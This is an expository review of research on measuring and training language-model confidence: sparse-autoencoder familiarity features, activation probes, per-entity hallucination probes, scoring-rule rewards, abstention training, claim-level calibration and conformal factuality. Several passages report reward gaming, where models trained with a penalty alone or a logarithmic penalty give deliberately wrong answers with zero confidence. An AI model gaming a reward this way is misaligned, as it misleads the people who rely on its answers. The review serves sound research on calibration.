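In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that encodes whether a name is familiar. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

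Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. The researchers then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names across all four types were in the middle layers.

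To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of the model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it normally declined to discuss. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the activations they altered, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

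The "unknown" feature also made later parts of the model attend less to the name. Those parts normally retrieve facts about the subject, so the feature appears to interfere with recall as well as making refusal more likely. The feature came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, which suggests that post-training used a mechanism that already existed.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude in 2025. In their account, the model refuses by default, and features for familiar names switch the refusal off. This can cause errors when a name is familiar but the model has not stored the requested fact. For example, if it has stored facts about an actor but not the name of the actor's mother, it may produce a plausible woman's name instead of refusing. Some of the associated errors about famous people could arise in this way, although Cheang and colleagues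 did not look for these features.

So familiarity with a name is a poor substitute for confidence in a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that would predict errors on questions the model did answer. The best one in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

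### When the visible text is enough

A probe is worth using only if it finds something that simpler methods miss. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this on logic problems. They had small models write the conclusion that followed from a set of premises, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

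They first marked answers by counting matching keywords. On new kinds of problem, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. They then replaced the keyword marks with verdicts from two leading language models, which matched on at least 99% of answers, and the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For a 4-billion-parameter model under these stricter marks, the text classifier scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so bad answers were easy to recognize by reading them.

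The keyword marks had also made the probe look better at detecting correctness than it was. Longer answers contain more keywords, so a probe that detects only length can predict the marks. Testing on new kinds of problem doesn't reveal this, because the marks there also favor long answers.

To remove such clues, Villuri and colleagues supplied the conclusions themselves and asked the model to reply only YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one small change. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters replied YES every time, so its replies did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

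Most of that information was also available in the output probabilities. The model always scored YES above NO, but the margin was larger for valid conclusions, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by shifting the scores towards the cut-off. This may partly explain why worked examples helped so much with P(True) in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments.

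The probe outperformed the output scores by 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 for one with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The gap was larger in a second task, where the model had to judge where an ant would end up after several moves on a grid. Each wrong position was the right answer to some other problem, so the position alone did not reveal whether an answer was correct. On paths of two or three moves, which the smallest model could partly follow, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the output scores 0.59. On longer paths, both were close to chance.

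A probe is therefore most clearly useful when a model has partly worked out an answer but doesn't use that work in its output. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Probes may find more on factual questions, where a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which they cite, measured a 40% relative gap between activations and output probabilities. Visible features should also be less useful for short factual answers, because a wrong date of birth looks much like a right one.

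Probes should also be compared with simply asking the model. In experiments on detecting lies rather than mistakes, Anthropic found that a model asked to classify its own statements as truthful or not did so with an average AUROC of 0.82.

### Invented names and dates in long texts

Most of these experiments score one short answer at a time. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes. They focused on names, dates, places and citations, because each occupies a definite stretch of text and a checker can look it up. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it.

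To produce training data, models wrote long answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labeled each name or date as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. These labeling mistakes limit both how well a probe can learn and how accurately researchers can measure its performance.

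Obeso and colleagues trained a linear probe and a stronger version with *adapters*, small trainable additions to the model's layers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Signal | Long general answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The training data contained no examples from the medical set, so the probes handled at least one new subject well. The form of the text mattered more than the subject. For a smaller Llama model, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used similar annotations with a Qwen model and also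 reported that probes did much better than measures based on token probabilities.

On the long general answers, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. Suppose a biography contains 40 names and dates, eight of them invented. At those rates, the probe would flag about six of the invented details and about three of the 32 supported ones, so roughly a third of its warnings would be false alarms.

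Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model in the middle of an answer and make it say "I don't know". They tried this on SimpleQA, where Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but a threshold low enough to reduce errors meaningfully also stopped about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

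It can also miss sentences that join two real names in a false relationship, such as the wrong pair of spouses, because they may contain no invented detail. Claude sometimes marked whole phrases in such cases, so the probes learned to catch some of these errors, although these errors were not the main target.

### Who can use a probe

A probe reads the model's activations, so only the company that runs a closed model can fit a probe to it. Cheang and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments for this reason.

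A customer could partly get around this by passing a closed model's answer through an open model that has a probe attached. Obeso and colleagues took probes trained on one model's text and tested them on text from four others, and the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. However, the activations come from the open model reading the answer, so they can't show how uncertain the closed model was, and the probe has to judge the text much as a well-informed reader would.

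Such a probe depends on what the model reading the text has learned. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better, and that all the probes did worse on text written by larger models. They suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognise when a larger model's statement is true. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they did not test text from the leading commercial systems, where this problem could be worse.

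A second model also has to read every answer, which takes more computation, and the labels are expensive either way. The main Llama probes used about 25,000 annotated answers, which Obeso and colleagues have released. Adapters can also change what the writing model produces. Penalizing such changes during training kept the smaller Llama model's writing quality and exam scores close to the original model's, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89.

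## Experiments that train models to report or act on their confidence

A developer can also train a model to include an accurate numerical confidence estimate in its replies. Customers of a closed model could then read the estimate without access to the model's activations, but the usual training reward does nothing to make the estimate accurate.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader checks the final answers, and training makes the correct replies more likely. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026)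 points out that this objective doesn't discourage confident errors.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through such training. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so most answers ended up with nearly the same confidence score.

### A reward for being right and for reporting truthfully

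Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty to the usual reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer, an example of a *proper scoring rule*, under which truthful reporting gets the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so

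expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

For example, suppose a model can answer with one of two dates, the first with a 70% chance of being right and the second with a 20% chance. Giving the first date with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Giving it with a confidence of 1 earns 0.40, and giving the second date with a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04.

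The reward needs both parts, because with the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero.

The scoring rule also affects whether a model is rewarded for trying to answer correctly. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, a model that truthfully reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, which is better than the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard question. In a toy guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. A model trained with it on ordinary questions did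 not collapse in this way, but it got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

### Results inside and outside the training subjects

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, a discussion of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence in the answer.

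They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
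| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written discussion of doubts. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same discussion lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A second version, trained on 15,000 maths problems, had a calibration error of 0.10 on maths, compared with 0.26 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Their accuracy was almost the same. But a separate classifier ranked the maths answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The improvement was also smaller when Damani and colleagues started from the newer Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing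 calibration methods lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, so better calibration may sometimes come with lower accuracy.

Calibration error varied widely across the six other sets. On TriviaQA, the HotpotQA-trained model had a calibration error of only 0.06. On SimpleQA, it got 12.1% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.34. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by reporting 12% for every answer. On a set of common-sense questions, it got 91.3% right and had a calibration error of 0.30. Because these accuracies are so close to 0% and 100%, errors this large must come mostly from overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on the common-sense questions. This is the hard-easy effect again, so a threshold chosen on one subject would be wrong for another.

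### Training the number to match the model's consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained mainly for faithfulness, meaning that the confidence number a model states should match how consistent its repeated answers are. Correctness and ordinary calibration were smaller parts of the reward.

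The model attaches a confidence to each sentence. A sentence counts as faithful if this number is close to the consistency of repeated samples. The model then predicts what share of its sentences are faithful, and training gives extra weight to replies that are more faithful than average:

weight = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If 80% of the sentences are faithful and the model predicts 80%, the weight is 2. If it predicts 50%, the weight is still 1.91, so errors in the self-assessment have little effect on the weight unless they are large.

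Liu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a factual question set, and tested them on ten sets, including some on maths and science. These are the averages for the two largest models. "Ordinary RL" uses the same rewards without the extra weight, and the Brier score compares the model's internal confidence with whether its answers are correct.

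| Model | Training | Faithfulness (0–1) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | Metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Ordinary RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | Metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Faithfulness transferred well, and was at least 0.81 on every set. But reported confidence can match a model's internal confidence even when that internal confidence is a poor guide to truth. Llama's Brier score after metacognitive feedback was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 50%.

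### Two forms of learned confidence

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation for why consistency transfers better than accuracy. They trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training data excluded the test topics. The predictions came from a probe and adapters rather than from text. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.73.

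In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the score followed accuracy more closely than consistency (how strongly the model's probabilities favour one option). For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were less familiar, the score followed consistency more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The scores of models trained on arithmetic also shifted to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

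Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the model uses a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the "third-person" view of an observer who has learned which topics someone is good at. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and transferred across subjects, while accuracy tracking appeared later and worked only on questions similar to the training questions.

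The form that transfers cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B often gave the correct option a probability near zero, but its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the level of chance. Semantic entropy misses these self-consistent errors too. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so training on written reasoning might teach models more.

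### Own knowledge or general difficulty

A model could also predict its errors by learning which questions are hard for models in general. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the models saw only the question, neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

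Xiao and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on each model's results alone. It also worked on models it had not seen, but less well on new question sets, where it needed some marked answers for recalibration.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations on the same question. The two kinds of probe did about equally well overall, but the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any private knowledge. On the factual questions where only one model was right, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but there was no such advantage in maths.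 This difference makes sense if models reason in similar ways but remember different facts.

Most of the learned skill therefore seems to concern the questions and answers rather than the particular model. This is useful for thresholding because a separate model can supply the confidence score. But that score would help least with facts that one model has stored and others have not.

### Training abstention instead of a number

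Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, reward a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward, which gives −1 for both abstentions and errors.

Training used CRAG, a set of factual questions with web documents. These are averages over CRAG and three other factual question sets, with no documents available:

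| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | Neutral abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Neutral abstention | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Out of every 100 questions, Llama lost about six correct answers and avoided 43 wrong ones. Qwen lost ten and avoided 58. When the models could read retrieved documents, Llama lost eight correct answers and Qwen lost ten.

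Even so, only about 60% of the answers that the models still gave were right. The reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstention a reward of 0.5, which raises this break-even probability to 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama's wrong answers then fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but its correct answers fell further, from 56.6% to 50.5%. A developer who wants a different threshold has to train the model again, whereas if a model gave a reliable confidence score, each user could choose their own threshold.

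An abstention reward teaches a model little about how far its confidence is above or below the threshold. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with such a reward and then asked it to state its confidence as a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

Training by example can make a model abstain too often on new subjects. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to questions it had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91% of school maths problems, although the original model got 83% of them right. The model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 3% and got 85% right.

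### Whether the gains survive further training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own material, which can make the model less likely to abstain when it should. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, Llama3-8B confidently answered questions about unknown facts that it would previously have declined to answer. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that fine-tuning generally worsened the Brier score of stated confidence on TruthfulQA, in one case by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale.

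Fine-tuning may change how readily a model admits ignorance without removing the underlying signal of what it knows. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA became much less willing to admit ignorance, but a probe could still separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. About 60 further training steps restored much of that willingness. Probes also need checking after further training. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a probe's rate of correct abstention fell from 67.85% to 61.94% after a model that answers questions about images was trained further on answers.

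These experiments started from ordinary models, so they give only indirect evidence about confidence trained with a scoring rule. One precaution would be to train confidence last. Damani and colleagues tried this on the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, training only its discussion and stated confidence. This mostly taught the model its average accuracy. The calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained answers and confidence together.

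### When the grader is wrong

A scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right is then accepted with probability 0.1 + 0.7p, so a model that is 90% likely to be right scores best by reporting 73% confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes maths training with random grading errors at these rates. Correcting the rewards for the known error rates kept accuracy close to that achieved with error-free grading, but the experiment did not measure stated confidence. In principle, the same correction would work for confidence, because such random errors preserve the ranking of answers by their probability of being right.

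Real graders' errors are less random. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match, so an answer worded differently from the key counted as wrong. When asked the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, but the key was "Lithuanian-born French". The low calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA therefore shows that the model predicted exact matches well, which is slightly different from predicting whether its answers were true. For maths, they kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors could make training unstable.

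Strict matching can also ruin abstention training. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, Llama abstained on nearly all the CRAG questions, answered 3.6% wrongly and got almost none right. If a grader rejects enough correct answers because of their wording, even a well-informed answer has less than a 50% chance of being marked correct, and abstaining becomes the best policy.

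A grader can also make a model falsely confident by accepting wrong answers. If it accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model earns the highest reward by giving that answer with a confidence of 1. Rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix this, because the falsehood then has the same score as a well-known truth. A language-model grader could make such mistakes on popular misconceptions, especially if it was trained on much the same text as the model it grades.

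## Confidence for single claims in long texts, and statistical guarantees

A single confidence score is of little use for an answer that mixes true and false claims. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) give the example of a language model that was asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. It answered no, gave the densities as 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, and added an explanation. Their program split the answer into five claims and judged three of them, or 60%, to be factual. The densities are right, and they show that the model's "no" is wrong. A score of 0.6 for the whole answer would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that the model got the question wrong.

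A score for a whole text is also ambiguous, because it could mean the expected share of claims that are true or the probability that all of them are true. If a text contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the expected share is 95%, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Splitting a text into claims

The usual remedy has four steps:

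1. Split the text into single claims, normally by prompting a language model.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Score each claim.
4. Keep the claims that score above a threshold, and flag or drop the rest.

This approach comes largely from *FActScore* (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, which evaluates long texts such as biographies. It divides a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is the fraction of its facts that the source supports. A model's score is the average over its texts, not counting requests it declines. The score doesn't measure completeness, so a model can raise it by writing less or declining hard requests.

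*FActScore* grades texts and does not predict which claims are true, but researchers can use its verdicts as the labels they need to test a confidence score. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind these verdicts: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that entries in the source do not conflict or overlap. The second assumption fails in the Jupiter example, where the wrong answer to the question matters more than either density but counts no more.

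Splitting can also introduce errors. Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented person:

"Anna Berg was born in Oslo in 1950. At 24 she founded a chess magazine there. It closed two years later."

A poor claim extractor might produce "It closed two years later", which nobody can check without its context. A better version is "The chess magazine that Anna Berg founded in 1974 closed in 1976". This makes sense alone, but it depends on the claims about Berg's birth and the magazine's founding. If Berg was really born in 1940, the years 1974 and 1976 are probably wrong too, and one mistake counts as three. If she never founded a magazine, it is unclear whether the claim about its closure is false or meaningless. If the system drops the claim about the founding but keeps the one about the closure, the text mentions the closure of a magazine it has not introduced.

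The labels also need checking. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 of the 100 as contradicted, but when the researchers checked those 20 by hand, only five were. In total, 83 claims were supported, and 12 could not be settled using Wikipedia. Confidence averaged 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. The ranking looks useful, but five errors are too few to measure it well, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.9.

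### A test of claim-level calibration

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested the whole procedure. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. From a manual check of 50 examples, the researchers estimate that splitting errors affected up to 8–12% of claims. They then combined two signals:

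confidence = α × consistency + (1 − α) × verification

Consistency is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, verification is the average probability of the claim's tokens. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, it is a verbal rating such as "high" or "somewhat low", converted to a number. The researchers tuned the weight α separately for each model where they had data to do so, and rescaled the resulting scores using questions with known answers.

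The study covered six models, but reports claim-level results for only five of them. This table compares their calibration errors with those of a simple score for the whole answer, which was stated confidence for DeepSeek-R1 and average token probability for the others:

| Model | TriviaQA, whole answer | TriviaQA, claims | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.506 |
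| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

Abbasli and colleagues conclude that the method reduces calibration error on factual questions. On TriviaQA, however, it did so for only two of the five models, and for Qwen, simply rescaling the whole-answer score worked better, with an error of 0.044. GPT-4o's calibration error fell to 0.006, but its scores became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.765 to 0.623. Its Brier score also worsened, from 0.163 to 0.208.

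The answers averaged only about four claims, so this was a weak test for long texts, where claim-level scores should help most.

The method did badly on TruthfulQA, which includes questions with false premises, such as "Why do people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep?" If the model's answer relies on the premise, its claims may all be fluent, consistent and wrong, and splitting the answer up produces several confident errors instead of one.

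Abbasli and colleagues therefore recommend cross-examining the model about its claims or looking for outside evidence. Their evidence for cross-examination is mixed. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.924 with DeepSeek-R1 but 0.411, worse than chance, with GPT-4o.

### Training models to express doubt in long texts

Splitting a text and verifying every claim took about six model calls per question in that study. A model that expressed its own confidence as it wrote would avoid the extra calls.

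Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to do this in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". They call a text linguistically calibrated if someone who reads it can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. The same text could therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

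Training had two stages. In the first, the base model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised them in one paragraph, with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared, and the base model learned to write such summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, which is −0.51 for a probability of 60% and −4.6 if a confident falsehood lowers it to 1%.

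The resulting model was about as accurate as versions trained only for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The improvement also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies, none of which were in the training data. But a program can't easily compare hedges in prose with a threshold.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, instead trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a language model with access to evidence graded the sentences, and the reward was higher when the score was close to the grade. A logarithmic reward can encourage a model to write deliberate falsehoods and mark them 0, as in Damani and colleagues' toy game. But Zhang and colleagues also rewarded informative text, and the answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

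On biographies, Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.25 when simply asked for its confidence, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the factual grades. After training, the figures were 0.04 and 0.65. The best earlier method, which compares several sampled texts, had almost the same rank correlation, 0.64, but a much higher calibration error, 0.30. Rescaling its scores might have closed some of the gap in calibration. The trained model's clearer advantage is speed, since it was 20 times faster. Combining the two methods raised the rank correlation by about 0.05.

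A sentence can still contain several claims. "Berg was born in Oslo in 1950" might get a score of 5 because the model is confident about the city but made up the year, or because it is unsure of both. Obeso and colleagues' probes avoid this ambiguity by scoring each name and date separately.

### Conformal factuality, step by step

A developer still has to choose a threshold. One option is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for obtaining guarantees from scores that may be poorly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to claims in long texts. With 99 answers for calibration and a target of 90%, it works like this:

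1. Collect 99 questions of the kind users will ask. Have the model answer them, split the answers into claims, score every claim and mark it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this cut-off, and have a language model join them into readable prose.

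Suppose one of the 99 answers has five claims. The true ones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Dropping everything that scores 0.6 or less removes both false claims and one true claim, so this answer's cut-off is 0.6. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible cut-off, and one whose highest-scoring claim is false loses all its claims.

A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the cut-offs are ranked together. It has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 places, in which case the chosen cut-off is high enough to remove every false claim. For *n* calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the general rule is to choose the cut-off in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

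The guarantee would be valid even with random scores, but the system would have to delete nearly everything to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto's best score was a frequency count. They had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported each claim.

### What the method guarantees

A 90% target guarantees that a filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, on average over questions like those in the calibration set. This is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer a failure.

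The guarantee applies to the average over all requests, not to any particular answer or subject. If 80% of users ask about famous people and always get an error-free text, and the rest ask about obscure people, the system can meet a 90% target even if half the texts about obscure people contain errors. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that the standard method was substantially less reliable for biographies of people who probably appeared rarely in the model's training data.

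The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With 99 calibration answers, the true success rate for one fixed cut-off typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, because some sets contain easier answers than others. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 answers per subject. They repeatedly set the cut-off on half of them and tested it on the other half, and the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test halves were small.

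Stricter targets need more data. A 99% target needs at least 99 answers, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. With exactly 99 answers, the rule for a 99% target selects the highest of the 99 cut-offs, so a single answer with a high-scoring falsehood determines how much the system deletes from every future answer.

The guarantee depends on which claims are labeled false. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by hand using Google and accepted subjective statements along with factual ones. An empty answer always counts as a success.

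### How much text survives

In Mohri and Hashimoto's test, about a quarter of GPT-4's original biographies were free of errors. Filtering out about half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from around 75% to around 90%.

Removing claims can leave quite plain text. From GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system removed his date and place of birth and his supposed award nominations, but kept his profession, newspaper and books. For a Colombian high jumper, it removed everything and suggested using a search engine.

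Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, filtering with the frequency score kept only 24% of the claims on average. They then used part of their data to find the combination of four scores that kept the most claims while still meeting the target, which raised the share to 39%.

They also let the guarantee vary from one answer to another instead of fixing it at 90%. The system estimates how strong a guarantee it can give while keeping at least 70% of the claims. For an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, meeting the 90% target required deleting almost everything, whereas a 63% guarantee left the answer nearly intact. Across the medical questions, the stated guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and roughly matched the measured success rates. But this partly brings back the original problem, because a reader who sees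 "63%" knows how likely the remaining text is to be free of errors but not which claim to doubt.

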